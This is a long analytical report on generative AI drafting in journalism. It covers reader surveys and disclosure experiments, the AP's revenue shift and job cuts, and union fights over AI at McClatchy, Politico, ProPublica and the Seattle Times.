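The AP's size gives its customers another reason to hold it to a stricter standard than their own. It publishes about 2,000 articles a day, ten times as many as the *New York Times*, according to News Machines. If AI drafted them all and one in a thousand went out with a made-up quote, customers would receive two such articles a day.

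Both remarks could be true for other reasons. Some customers may have changed their minds between March 2025 and March 2026, as models improved. Rinehart also spoke first of "businesses" and later of "editors", and a company's lawyers may forbid something its editors would like.

Many local editors would probably accept an AI draft of a routine story from their own town, so part of her claim is believable. Her colleagues were offended by the other part, that these editors would prefer the AI draft to a person's article, and there is little evidence for it beyond her word and Tani's impression. Her remark in Texas is evidence against it in the case of AP journalists, because those customers wanted the journalists' articles kept free of generative AI.

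### What readers say they want

*Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) presents the latest round of the main international survey on this question, which Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute has helped run since 2025. The polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, between 14 August and 28 September. Twelve percent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19 percent with news made by AI under human oversight, and 67 percent with news made by people.

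These attitudes have hardly changed. The 2025 figures, from six countries, were 12, 21 and 62 percent, and the researchers treat differences of two points or less as meaningless. The rise from 62 to 67 might be real or might come partly from the three countries the researchers added. Older results look similar. In an earlier Reuters Institute survey reported by IBC, 52 percent of Americans and 63 percent of Britons said they would be uncomfortable with news produced mostly with AI.

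Over the same period, the share of people using a tool such as ChatGPT each week rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025 and 51 percent in 2026 in the six countries that have taken part every year. Simon had suggested to Oremus and Nover in early 2026 that people's preference for human-written journalism could change if they found value in articles made with AI. His data from that autumn show no sign of this yet, but many respondents may never have knowingly read such an article. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that only 24 percent had seen a label in the past week saying that AI had made some content.

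The surveys are seriously limited as evidence about AI drafting because their main question doesn't separate reporting from writing. Someone asked about news made mostly by AI with a human overseeing it may well imagine that no reporter was involved. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), comfort rose from 21 percent for news made that way to 43 percent when a person led the work with some help from AI. Quinn would put his rewrite desk in the second category, since Hannah Drown does the reporting and decides what the news is, but his critics would put it in the first because a model writes the draft.

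In the same survey, 55 percent were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar, and 53 percent with AI translation. Only 30 percent were comfortable with AI rewriting an article for different audiences, the listed task closest to drafting from notes. That suggests most people wouldn't much like the Cleveland arrangement even if an interviewer explained it properly, but this is a guess.

A note saying that staff reviewed an article may not reassure readers, especially those who distrust the news. Only 33 percent thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57 percent among people who strongly trust the news and 19 percent among those who strongly distrust it.

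In Simon's latest figures, 9 percent of people in the six countries used AI for news weekly, up from 3 percent in 2024. Across all nine countries, 72 percent of those who used it this way trusted the answers. Their main reason for using AI was speed and ease, chosen by 64 percent, while 21 percent thought it more reliable than other sources. This supports Rinehart's side less than it seems to, because a chatbot saves readers time, while drafting articles with AI saves time only for the newspaper.

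One article about the survey is an example of the kind of news that 19 percent are comfortable with. According to a note at the end of *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), AI drafted the text and editors then "carefully edited" it. Its main figures match Simon's. But one sentence begins "The supplied source does not address whether labeling", which reads like a model's remark about the material in its prompt and would make very little sense to a reader. The picture caption also says that the use of AI for information nearly doubled in a year, but the article's own figures show a rise from 24 to 38 percent, an increase of a little under 60 percent. It is unclear whether a person or a model wrote the caption. Neither error is serious, and a hurried reporter could have made the second.

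### Separating the text from the label

People may dislike the idea of AI-written news and still like the articles. A blind test, in which readers judge texts without being told who or what wrote them, can show whether they do. A more informative version varies both who really wrote the article and who readers are told wrote it, which requires lying to some of them.

The researchers get two versions of each story, one written by a reporter and one by a model. They tell half the readers of each version that a reporter wrote it and the other half that AI did, which makes four groups. The ratings below, out of ten, are invented.

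| | Readers are told a reporter wrote it | Readers are told AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter wrote it | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| AI wrote it | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Comparing the row averages shows the effect of the text. The AI articles average (7.0 + 6.0) ÷ 2 = 6.5 and the reporters' articles (6.6 + 5.8) ÷ 2 = 6.2, so the AI text scores 0.3 higher. Comparing the column averages shows the effect of the label. Articles with the AI label average (5.8 + 6.0) ÷ 2 = 5.9 and those with the reporter label 6.8, so the AI label lowers the score by 0.9.

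A newspaper that labels every article honestly would publish only two of the experiment's four combinations of author and label. Its readers would rate a reporter's article 6.6 and an AI article 6.0. The gap is 0.6 because the AI label lowers the rating by 0.9 while the AI text raises it by 0.3. If the newspaper passed its AI articles off as human, they would score 7.0, higher than the reporter's. One side in the AP dispute could accurately cite this experiment to say that readers rate AI text higher, and the other to say that readers prefer human journalism.

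Page views, which Quinn cites, can't separate the two effects either, since most people click on a headline before they know who wrote the article.

### What readers do when nobody tells them

Good recent blind tests of whole news articles are scarce, and most of the evidence comes from other kinds of writing. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of scientific abstracts that separates real from stated authorship, reviews several earlier experiments. In one, people preferred AI-written answers when the source was hidden, but the preference shrank once they learned the source. The same happened with advertisements. Students preferred correct answers from ChatGPT to those of experts until researchers labeled the answers.

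*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) cites research showing that people are increasingly unable to tell AI text from human writing, even if they know a lot about language models. It also cites studies in which AI text scored as well as or better than human text, especially where people valued efficiency and accuracy. Those qualities matter in a short news story about a road closure.

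Newer models write better than the ones used in these experiments, so a repeat of the blind comparisons would probably favour AI by more. But the results should be applied to news with caution. An advertisement doesn't have to be true, and a reader who has only the finished article can't know what the model left out or got wrong. In Lorain County, a reader might find the cruisers story clear without noticing that the sheriff's reply was missing. Blind tests measure whether an article reads well, but the AP's objectors had other complaints too.

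### Labels that readers ask for and then mark down

The evidence on labels is stronger, and some of it concerns news. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier experiments. In one, people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, regardless of whether the headlines were true or whether a person or AI had written them. The experimenters thought readers took the label to mean nobody had supervised the AI. In another experiment, readers judged articles labelled as AI-generated to be accurate and fair but trusted them less. Listing the articles' sources reduced this loss of trust.

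Prajod and colleagues then ran their own experiment to test whether a fuller explanation would help. They took six articles from outlets such as the BBC and CNN, three on politics and three on lifestyle, and had ChatGPT make two versions of each, one with very small changes and one substantially rewritten. Forty people read the articles in a laboratory, as the work of a fictional news outlet. Some articles had no disclosure, and some had one line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." Others had a paragraph that described what the AI had done, said that people had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

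Participants rated each article for fairness, bias and accuracy on a five-point scale. They could spend a token to see where an article came from, and at the end of each session they said whether they would subscribe. Compared with no note, the one-line note made little difference to trust or willingness to subscribe, while the detailed paragraph lowered both. Participants checked sources more often with the one-line note, and most often with the paragraph. In interviews, however, about two thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version.

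The result is suggestive, but the study was small. If its two groups were the same size, each had 20 people, and a simple comparison of groups that small usually misses all but large differences. Having each person read several articles helps somewhat. The evidence that a one-line label does no harm is therefore much weaker than the evidence that a detailed label does harm.

The wording of the notes also makes the result harder to interpret. For the lightly edited articles, the one-line note mentioned only "an extra layer" of editing before publication, while the detailed paragraph said that AI had supported the structure, the language and "fact-check suggestions". Readers may have lost trust because they learned more about the process, or because the paragraph described much more use of AI. The study can't distinguish the two explanations, which limits its use to newspapers deciding how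 to word their notes.

Every article in the experiment involved AI, so the experiment measured only the effect of disclosure, not whether readers would have preferred a reporter's version. Participants were also told to read the disclosure, which was at the top. The Plain Dealer's note is a single line at the bottom of the article, where many readers will never see it. On this evidence, a note like that probably reduces trust in the paper only slightly, mainly because it gives readers so little information.

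People can reasonably want a label and then trust the labelled article less. They want to know when to be careful, and the extra source-checking suggests that some of them used the label that way. The label also corrects a mistaken assumption, since most readers probably assume that a person wrote an unlabelled article. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, only about 15 percent of people often or always suspected that news outlets had used AI without saying so.

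Readers may also be judging effort and legitimacy. *LLM or Human?* describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust in the people and organisations that disclosed it, because others saw their conduct as less legitimate. In a separate study, readers rated the text's quality the same but thought less of the author's qualifications and effort. An AP reporter, whose name would be on the article, might reasonably worry about that second result.

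Mahadevan and Holan cite data from Poynter and the University of Minnesota as showing that disclosure is crucial to audiences' trust, and readers who find out later that AI wrote an article may react worse than those who knew from the start. To extend the invented table, suppose the AI article scores 6.0 with the label and 7.0 without it, but 3.0 if readers discover the truth. Hiding AI use then gives a higher expected score only if the chance of discovery is below one in four. A newsroom that publishes AI-drafted stories every day, with dozens of employees who know about it, can't count on the chance staying that low, and discovery would also damage readers' opinion of its other articles.

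Readers' views also depend on the type of story. Prajod and colleagues cite research in which audiences accepted AI more readily for weather, financial updates and sports results than for investigations and sensitive subjects. Abu-Fadel notes that discomfort in the 2026 survey was especially high for commentary and opinion. These findings roughly match Rinehart's suggestion that reporters keep the stories they care about. They also fit the AP's long record of automated earnings reports, which few readers seem to have minded.

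Readers don't prefer AI-written news when they know AI wrote it, and three years of surveys show no sign that they are becoming more favorable to it. If they weren't told, many would probably rate an AI draft of a routine story as highly as a reporter's version, and perhaps higher, though that is an extrapolation from research on answers, advertisements and older models. An editor who likes an AI draft because it reads well may be right about the prose, but readers will judge the article knowing that AI wrote it if the label is easy to see.

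## Money and jobs at the AP after March 2026

Readers' dislike of AI-written news affects the AP less directly than it affects a newspaper, because the AP gets most of its income from other businesses. Newspapers founded the agency to share the cost of reporting and once provided most of its revenue. By April 2026, a month after the argument on Slack, the big newspaper companies' share had fallen to 10 percent, or a little less according to Kristin Heitmann, the AP's chief revenue officer, in Axios' *AP plans staff cuts, restructuring amid broader business shift* (2026).

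### The new customers

Bauder and Lichtenberg reported that the AP's revenue from newspapers had fallen 25 percent in four years. Gannett and McClatchy, two of the largest American newspaper chains, dropped the agency in 2024, citing costs. In spring 2026 the AP learned that Lee Enterprises, which publishes *The Buffalo News* and the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, wanted to leave its contract before it expired that December.

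Over the same four years, revenue from technology companies tripled. In 2023 the AP leased part of its text archive to OpenAI. In 2025 it agreed to supply news for Google's Gemini chatbot, and in March 2026 it agreed to sell US election data to Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The latest deal, which the AP announced on 30 November in *AP news is now available through Siri AI* (2026), brings its news to a more conversational version of Apple's assistant. Axios also lists Microsoft and Amazon as customers.

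OpenAI wanted the AP's old articles, while Google and Apple want current news to answer their users' questions. Kalshi wants vote counts, which it would need even if language models didn't exist. So growth in revenue from technology companies isn't necessarily growth in revenue from AI.

The 200 percent rise also doesn't show how large that revenue is, because the AP hasn't published the starting figure. Julie Pace, the executive editor, described the AP's total revenue to Axios as stable. Assuming it has stayed the same, technology companies now provide 3 percent of it if they provided 1 percent four years ago. If they provided 10 percent, they now provide 30 percent and are far more important to the AP than newspapers.

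On the same assumption, if newspapers provide 10 percent of revenue after a fall of 25 percent, they provided about 13.3 percent four years ago (10 ÷ 0.75), so the AP lost about 3.3 percent of its total revenue. Technology companies could have made up that loss by growing from 1.7 percent to 5 percent, and they would still be paying only half as much as newspapers. The calculation is rough because the 10 percent refers to big newspaper companies, while the 25 percent fall may cover smaller ones too. But it suggests that most of the newspapers' decline as AP customers happened before ChatGPT existed.

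Pace said the AP was profitable and was restructuring because its audiences and revenue were "coming from different places", not because they were shrinking. That makes the cuts harder to defend as necessary for survival, though an organisation can reasonably stop producing work that fewer customers want before it loses money.

### From buyouts to Noida

On 6 April, the AP offered buyouts to more than 120 US journalists, by the union's count. Pace told staff in a memo that the changes would mostly affect the US news team and were meant to fit the needs of the AP's largest customers, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *The Associated Press to cut under 5% of global news staff* (2026). Many AP journalists still worked in a structure built to supply newspapers and broadcasters state by state. The AP wanted more of them on national beats and in rapid-response teams, whose members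 cover the day's biggest stories from wherever they live.

Pace promised to cut less than 5 percent of the global staff, but the AP doesn't publish its headcount. In *AP says it will offer buyouts*, Bauder (2026) cited an undated outside estimate of 3,700, which would mean fewer than 185 jobs cut. Since only US journalists received offers, the percentage cut among them would be higher than for the whole staff.

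The number of buyout offers differed from the number of jobs the AP meant to cut. The News Media Guild's *Article 6 Job Security* (2024), part of the union's contract with the AP, generally requires the company to ask for volunteers among all employees in an affected job category before laying anyone off. If too few volunteer, the AP must usually lay off those with the shortest service first, provided the employees who stay can do the remaining work. The contract therefore prescribes the order followed in 2026, buyouts first and layoffs later, for any large cut, whatever its cause.

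About 40 people took the offer. On a Friday in May, the AP laid off 20 more, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AP finishes US restructuring with round of 20 layoffs* (2026). The union received an email just before 10 a.m. saying that the layoffs were coming and that it was the affected employees' last day. Kimberlee Kruesi, an AP reporter and the union's acting president, pointed out that the AP had just dismissed experienced photographers while claiming to prioritise visual journalism.

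More cuts followed, this time among video and photo staff. In June, Pace told staff about a production hub in India. TheWrap's *AP Defends Offshoring Production Jobs to India as More Layoffs Loom* quotes her memo, in which she said the hub would enlarge the production staff and improve speed and quality. She acknowledged that it would affect production staff in the United States. By late August, the AP was preparing to lay off 20 American video producers and planned to cut 10 photo editing jobs in the US and 10 video production jobs in London, according to NewscastStudio's *AP laying off 20 video production staffers* (2026). On 9 November, it told the union that it would move eight photo editing jobs to India, probably the remainder of the 10 in the August plan.

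The table lists the US cuts, using the union's numbers.

| 2026 | Jobs | Work affected | What was to happen to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to May | About 40 buyouts | Mostly US news | Less of a focus on newspapers' needs |
| May | 20 layoffs | US news, photography, investigations, business and sports | The same restructuring |
| August | 20 layoffs | Video production | Mostly to Noida, near New Delhi |
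| November | 8 planned cuts | Photo editing | To new hires in India |

The 88 jobs are a small part of a staff of more than 3,000, but they follow an 8 percent cut in 2024. Tony Winton, who runs the union's office, told NewscastStudio that layoffs and buyouts had reduced union membership at the AP by about 150 since then. Robert Picard of the Reuters Institute had warned in Straight Arrow News' *Print fades at the AP* that layoffs often follow buyouts. In the same article, Seth Stern of the Freedom of the Press Foundation hoped that new visual jobs would make up for the lost print ones. This had partly happened by April, as the AP had doubled the number of its US video journalists in the field since 2022, but the later cuts were to visual jobs.

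The union's main objection to the India hub is that its staff will lack knowledge of the United States. Winton gave the example of police body-camera footage. A producer may need to know a state's public records law to obtain the footage, and must then verify and credit it properly. This resembles Diakopoulos's worry that a language model will lack information about what matters in Lorain County, except that here the AP is replacing experienced people with other people. The new staff can learn American public records law, but probably not in time for their first requests.

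Patrick Maks, an AP spokesman, replied that the agency expected the hub to expand its visual production and that more than 80 percent of its output is now visual. If that figure is right, AI drafting concerns less than a fifth of the AP's output, although a count of items would treat a photograph and a long investigation as equal.

### The case against moving the photo jobs

The union says moving the eight jobs breaches its contract, and it is seeking a ruling from an arbitrator, an outside person whose decision binds both sides (Katz, 2026, *AP News Labor Group Blasts Agency's Photo Layoffs in Move to India*). The AP says it follows its labour agreement, according to Journalism Pakistan's *AP union challenges plan to move eight photo jobs to India*.

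The same union had just won a similar case. On 8 September an arbitrator found that Oxford University Press had breached its contract by laying off 13 people and moving their work to Britain, according to the News Media Guild's *Guild wins historic offshoring case at Oxford University Press* (2026). The ruling should encourage the AP's photo editors, but their contract is different. The Oxford layoffs happened in 2024, so if the AP case takes as long, the editors will have been out of work for about two years before they know whether the AP was allowed to dismiss them.

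### The request to bargain over AI

In April, the union separately complained that the AP had ignored a request to bargain over AI that the union made the week before the buyouts. A union spokesman told Cohen that the request came after the AP told staff it was planning big changes. The AP had no immediate comment for Bauder, who worked there, or Lichtenberg. Its media relations manager, Nicole Meir, emailed Cohen's site the next day. In the part of her email that he published, she disputed a headline but didn't mention the request.

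During contract talks in 2023, the AP formally refused to let the union review the OpenAI deal, according to Study Hall's *How The AP News Guild Is Fighting Back*. The union did win some protection in the resulting contract, which the News Media Guild's *Bargaining* (2023) called "unprecedented". Under the job security article, generative AI "shall not be used to enable the layoff of an employee" or to eliminate a position the contract covers.

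The article is more permissive about writing. It lets generative AI "perform the work of news production" if employees are directly involved, they oversee it, and the use complies with AP standards. A reporter who gave her notes to a model and checked the draft would probably meet the first two conditions, so the contract alone doesn't rule out Rinehart's scenario. The AP's standards may, but management writes those and can change them.

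The contract also requires the AP to give the union six months' notice before installing automation that would reduce staff, but it explicitly excludes generative AI. The union therefore isn't guaranteed the warning that would help it enforce the contract's ban on AI layoffs, which gives it good reason to ask for talks as soon as managers mention big changes.

Neither side seems to have announced any bargaining over AI since April. The contract expires on 2 January 2027, and the News Media Guild's *Article 34 Duration and Renewal* (2024) allows either side to open negotiations for a new one by giving written notice between 120 and 60 days beforehand, which was 4 September to 3 November. Whether either side gave notice isn't public. If there is no new agreement by the expiry date, the old one stays in force until one side gives 14 days' notice to end it, so the ban on AI layoffs would not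 automatically lapse in January.

### Are models replacing AP reporters?

Many people connected the job cuts to AI as soon as the AP announced them. *People's World* opened its report with "AI has hit the AP" and said that at least 120 people had received layoff notices as a result. They had actually received buyout offers, and the article gave no example of AI taking over their work. Headlines may have contributed to the confusion. *Fortune* presented the buyouts as part of a "wider AI transformation of the industry", while the headline on the AP's first version of the story called them part of a pivot away from newspaper journalism.

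AI could affect jobs at the AP by bringing in revenue, by helping its journalists, or by replacing them. The evidence for revenue is very strong, since Google and Apple pay the AP for news. Those payments could help keep reporters employed. They could also change which reporters the AP wants, if technology companies care more about national news than about state legislatures. In that case, AI would have influenced the cuts even if the AP never used it to write articles.

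Cohen confused earning revenue from AI companies with using AI to replace journalists. Meir had told his site that the changes "are not related to AI initiatives", and he replied that the AP's own story had described plans for revenue from companies investing in AI. An agency can sell news to an AI company and still have people write all of it. But Meir's denial was broader than it needed to be. The AP's account presented the buyouts as part of a shift that included those new sources of revenue, so her denial is convincing only if "AI initiatives" means the use of AI inside the newsroom.

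AI saves AP journalists time on tasks such as transcription and translation. That could lead to job cuts even if no model drafts an article. Suppose five editors translate and summarise stories, and AI tools let four of them do the same amount of work. If the AP then lays off the fifth, the union could argue that AI "enabled" the layoff. The AP could reply that it cut the job because newspapers were buying less from it. Both could be true, and the contract doesn't define how large a part AI must play in a layoff to have "enabled" it.

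The claim that AI writing is replacing reporters has the least support. The August and November cuts affect video and photo work, which people in India are due to take over. The 60 departures in the spring are harder to judge, because they included people who covered business and sports, where the AP has automated some stories for years. But the AP said it was moving away from the kind of coverage it had built for newspapers, and AI would not be replacing reporters on any subject it stops covering.

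The AP's denial is weak evidence, because the contract gives it a strong reason to deny that AI enabled a layoff even if it did. The union's behaviour is more informative. The union has an interest in making that accusation and a contract clause to support it, but it took the photo jobs to arbitration over their move to India. Its April statement accused the AP of getting rid of experienced staff and flirting with AI, but didn't claim that one caused the other. In May, its complaint in TheWrap's *AP News Lays Off 20 US-Based Journalists in Pivot Away From Print* was about video work going to India. But the union may lack the documents to prove a link with AI, since the AP decides which documents the union can see.

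Records of the AP's output before and after the cuts would be much better evidence, but nobody has published any. Suppose 12 reporters wrote 60 routine stories a week and four of them left. If the AP now publishes 40 such stories, it has probably cut its coverage to match its staff. If it still publishes 60 and models draft 20 of them, AI has replaced much of the departed reporters' writing, though someone would still have to gather the facts for those 20 stories. A staffing plan that included savings from AI would be more direct evidence. Nobody has published one, but an arbitrator might be able to make the AP produce one.

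The AP's customers probably already use language models to write from its reporters' work. When someone asks Gemini about a Senate vote, the chatbot typically composes its own answer and may use the AP's story as a source. An AP journalist has checked the story, but nobody at the AP reads the chatbot's answer before the user does.

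## Has resistance changed anything? Adoption, contracts and strikes

The AP's journalists have no say in how Gemini words its answers, but they and journalists elsewhere have tried to influence how their own employers use AI. "Resistance is futile" could mean that AI-written news will spread whatever journalists do, or that journalists can't shape how newsrooms use it. Even if the first is true, a union that fails to keep AI out of a newspaper may still get the paper to check and label AI output, or prevent AI from eliminating jobs.

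### How much AI text newspapers publish

American newspapers were already publishing a good deal of AI text before Rinehart wrote her messages. The main evidence is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, led from the University of Maryland, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between mid-June and mid-September 2025 and ran each one through Pangram, a program that estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram classed about 5 percent as AI-generated and 4 percent as a mixture of AI and human writing, 9.1 percent in total.

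Two of the researchers developed Pangram, so its accuracy deserves scrutiny. The audit also covered opinion pieces from three national newspapers, including 5,029 published before December 2022, when almost nobody had used ChatGPT. Pangram flagged five of those, or 0.1 percent. If it wrongly flagged news articles at the same rate, only about 170 of the 17,059 it flagged would be false alarms.

The researchers also ran another detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. It agreed with Pangram on 98 percent of the articles Pangram labeled human and 78 percent of those it labeled AI. If those rates held for the whole sample, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.6 percent of it, though not always the same articles as Pangram. The overall percentage is therefore more reliable than the label on any one article.

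But a detector analyzes only the finished text and can't show whether a reporter gave her notes to ChatGPT, had a model rework her own draft, or pasted in a press release that a school district had written with AI. Only the first is AI drafting in Rinehart's sense, so articles drafted that way probably made up less than 9.1 percent of the total.

Her forecast was about local papers, where AI text was more common. Pangram flagged 1.7 percent of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. It flagged 28 percent of weather stories but 5 percent of those about crime and the law. Advance, which Rinehart said "got there first", was among the heaviest users, and Pangram flagged 81 percent of its weather coverage. Much of this is routine copy that few people would strike over.

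Newspapers seldom told readers that they had used AI. The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 papers, 186 had no public policy on AI use. The researchers separately checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles, and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. Papers that publish AI text may also have the fewest editors, which could explain part of the gap.

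The audit shows that AI text had spread widely without much public argument, although more than 90 percent of articles still appeared to be written by humans in the summer of 2025. The AI share has probably risen since, because big chains have introduced new tools. On the opinion pages of the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post*, it rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025. Guest contributors were much more likely than staff columnists to be responsible for this text, and a staff union could have done little about it because they work outside the newsroom.

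### McClatchy's tool and the names on its stories

Two weeks after Semafor published Rinehart's messages, McClatchy executives held a staff meeting to promote a program called the Content Scaling Agent. According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, a journalist gives the program the web address of one or more published McClatchy articles, then chooses up to five target audiences and a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The program, which runs on Claude, writes a new version, which can be a bulleted summary, a video script or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google. A person is supposed to review it before publication.

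In April, for example, the *Miami Herald* published a story of nearly 1,100 words about a supermarket chain that might remove the scales on which customers weigh themselves. Eight days later it published a 212-word version in bullet points, with a note about AI and a link to the original.

The Plain Dealer's desk starts from notes, whereas McClatchy's tool starts from an article that a reporter has already written. It produces more articles from the same reporting, but it can't spare the reporter from writing the story, which was the benefit Rinehart described. Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, said at the meeting that "we need more stories and we need more inventory". Several McClatchy journalists said the tool had added to their work because they had to check and correct its output, according to *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, a What's New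 in Publishing article that summarises an investigation by Straight Arrow.

McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", but Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) treated this claim with scorn. Even a tool that met that standard could produce a worthless article. A reporter at the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania had written that a military museum would stay closed for renovation until the following year. The tool turned this into an article that told people looking for something to do on Memorial Day weekend that the museum was still closed.

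The main fight was over bylines. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reported that on 27 March more than 30 journalists at the *Sacramento Bee* told management they would withhold their names from the tool's stories. The newsroom had 40 journalists, according to CapRadio (2026). Their union contract allowed this, and on 1 April the paper's executive editor confirmed that their bylines would stay off AI-generated stories, according to The Washington Times (2026).

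Ariane Lange, the vice chair of the union there, explained her objection in Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). She reports on traffic deaths and interviews the victims' families. She asks them to trust her, but now she also has to warn them that her employer may feed their story to a chatbot and publish it as "five key takeaways".

Elsewhere the wording depended on whether the paper had a union. The *Miami Herald*, which is unionized, described such stories as "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter. The *Centre Daily Times*, which had no union then, credited the reporting to the journalist by name and added that the story was "produced with AI assistance". Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, told the March meeting that where a contract didn't let reporters remove their names, "we're going to use their name".

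This comparison is unusually good evidence about what contracts do, because the company and the tool were the same but the union terms differed. The contracts affected whose name appeared on the stories but didn't stop the company from publishing them. Vetter said that if reporters withheld their bylines, "We're going to do it anyway", with an editor's name on the article instead.

Withholding a name may still hurt the company. Nelson said reporters' names were needed to show "authority" to Google, so if he is right, stories without them should attract fewer readers. But it could hurt reporters too. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer and secretary of the Idaho union, said colleagues at the *Idaho Statesman* feared that without their names on AI stories they would fall behind in page views, which managers track. Nelson had told staff that journalists who were "defiant will fall behind".

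Unions representing the Miami, Sacramento, Kansas City, Idaho and Washington State newsrooms filed grievances, arguing that McClatchy had not given the notice their contracts require before a major technological change. The company kept using the tool, which wrote four of its top five articles in April, What's New in Publishing reported.

AI text spread at McClatchy despite the journalists' objections, as Rinehart's forecast implied. But at a meeting on 6 November, executives said that paid digital subscriptions had fallen 17 percent and unique visitors 39 percent in a year, according to *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Changes at Google have cut traffic to many publishers, and McClatchy had just dismissed much of its staff, so these figures don't show that AI articles drove readers away. They still weaken the argument that competition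 makes AI drafting unavoidable, because rivals have little reason to copy a strategy that doesn't make money.

### Politico and the right to be told

Resistance won its clearest victory at Politico, before Rinehart called it futile. Its journalists ratified a contract in 2024 that requires 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company introduces an AI tool that would materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs. The contract also requires human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. That August their union filed grievances over two AI products. One posted live summaries of the Democratic convention, and later of the vice-presidential debate, on the homepage. The other generated 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers.

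An arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had given the union neither notice nor a chance to bargain, and that nobody had edited either product's output. The live summaries contained factual errors that Politico did not correct. He wrote that AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

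The ruling enforced a procedure but didn't bar newsrooms from using AI to draft articles. Politico had published machine output that no journalist reviewed, which Quinn and the AP both say they don't do. A newsroom that gave notice, bargained and had an editor check each draft could comply with the same contract.

The ruling still had a large practical effect. After months of negotiation in 2026, Politico agreed to shut down the report-writing tool and not to revive the summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *VICTORY*. This was a reversal for a company owned by Döpfner's Axel Springer. But the ruling came 15 months after the first grievances, long after the convention and the debate were over.

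Politico's leaders said in a statement that they respected the decision but did not "plan on being left behind" and would keep embracing technology (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). The union had won a say in future tools and the shutdown of two existing ones, but its membership fell from over 270 when it announced the ruling to over 225 when it announced the shutdown. The union didn't attribute the drop to AI, but its victory evidently didn't keep the newsroom from shrinking.

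Journalists at three small papers in Skagit County, Washington, won a weaker version of the right to notice. They struck for three days in late July 2026 and ratified a two-year contract on 4 September. Fletcher (2026) reports in *Skagit News Workers settle for deal* that the company must tell them when it changes its AI rules and, if they ask, negotiate over the effects. The company can still change the rules whenever it likes. Cameron Martinez, a reporter at the *Skagit Valley Herald*, called this a good compromise but "not like the real solid ruling that I was hoping for".

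### ProPublica and the argument for flexibility

A union of about 150 people at ProPublica, a nonprofit known for investigations, went on strike for 24 hours on 8 April 2026. Negotiations over their first contract had begun in December 2023. The union wanted rules on layoffs, protection from dismissal without good reason, and a say over AI. According to Poynter (2026), one proposal would have let journalists refuse to use an AI tool without punishment if they believed in good faith that it would introduce errors or breach the company's ethics rules.

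Three weeks after the strike, the two sides still hadn't reached an agreement, although the union had authorised four more strike days. ProPublica had promised not to make digital replicas of its employees, and in March it had published its own AI principles. Mark Olalde, a reporter on the bargaining committee, said the principles contained nothing about job protection or the union's right to bargain.

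Management argued that nobody knows where the technology will be by the end of a multiyear contract. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told Columbia Journalism Review that a contract was not "a useful vehicle to make any explicit guarantees" about AI. Managers at the *New York Times* made a similar case. The paper's editorial principles already require people to guide and review generative AI in the newsroom, but managers resisted putting that requirement into a contract.

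This argument has some merit, because language models have changed a great deal since 2023 and a badly worded ban can outlast its purpose. Clark, the Idaho union officer, worried while bargaining with McClatchy that a ban on AI-made images might also stop his paper from showing readers what a flood would look like.

But a promise that a company can withdraw protects journalists only while the company chooses to keep it. In April, McClatchy removed the public AI guidelines from the *Miami Herald*'s website and changed its tool so that explainers written for Google no longer automatically carried an AI notice. The objection about changing technology is also weak when applied to human review, because requiring someone to read an article before publication doesn't depend on predicting how good the next model will be.

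In a draft contract for McClatchy's papers in the Pacific Northwest, the union proposed that AI-created content appear only "at the direction of and with the editorial review of human beings". Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reports that the company crossed out the sentence and suggested limiting it to content "substantially" created by AI. Editors would then have had to decide how much AI text was substantial before they knew whether the rule applied.

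The company did accept that generative AI "shall not be employed to perform newsgathering", such as interviewing sources or requesting public records. Rinehart proposed the same division of labour.

### A ban on writing, and rules for checking

The *Seattle Times*, by contrast, has gone furthest in restricting AI. In contract talks, it agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026). If that term goes into a final contract, it will forbid what Rinehart suggested. The agreement also shows that a large regional newspaper can decide not to have AI write stories, although Rinehart expected local newsrooms to follow Advance.

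The paper's journalists still picketed its offices on 30 September. *Seattle Times Journalists Picket Newsroom Over Low Pay* (Pauli, 2026) reported their union's claims that copy editors, photographers and others had no protection, and that the owners had refused to promise not to replace workers with AI. A newspaper could fully obey the ban on AI writing and still give all its copy-editing to a model, so protecting writing does not necessarily protect jobs.

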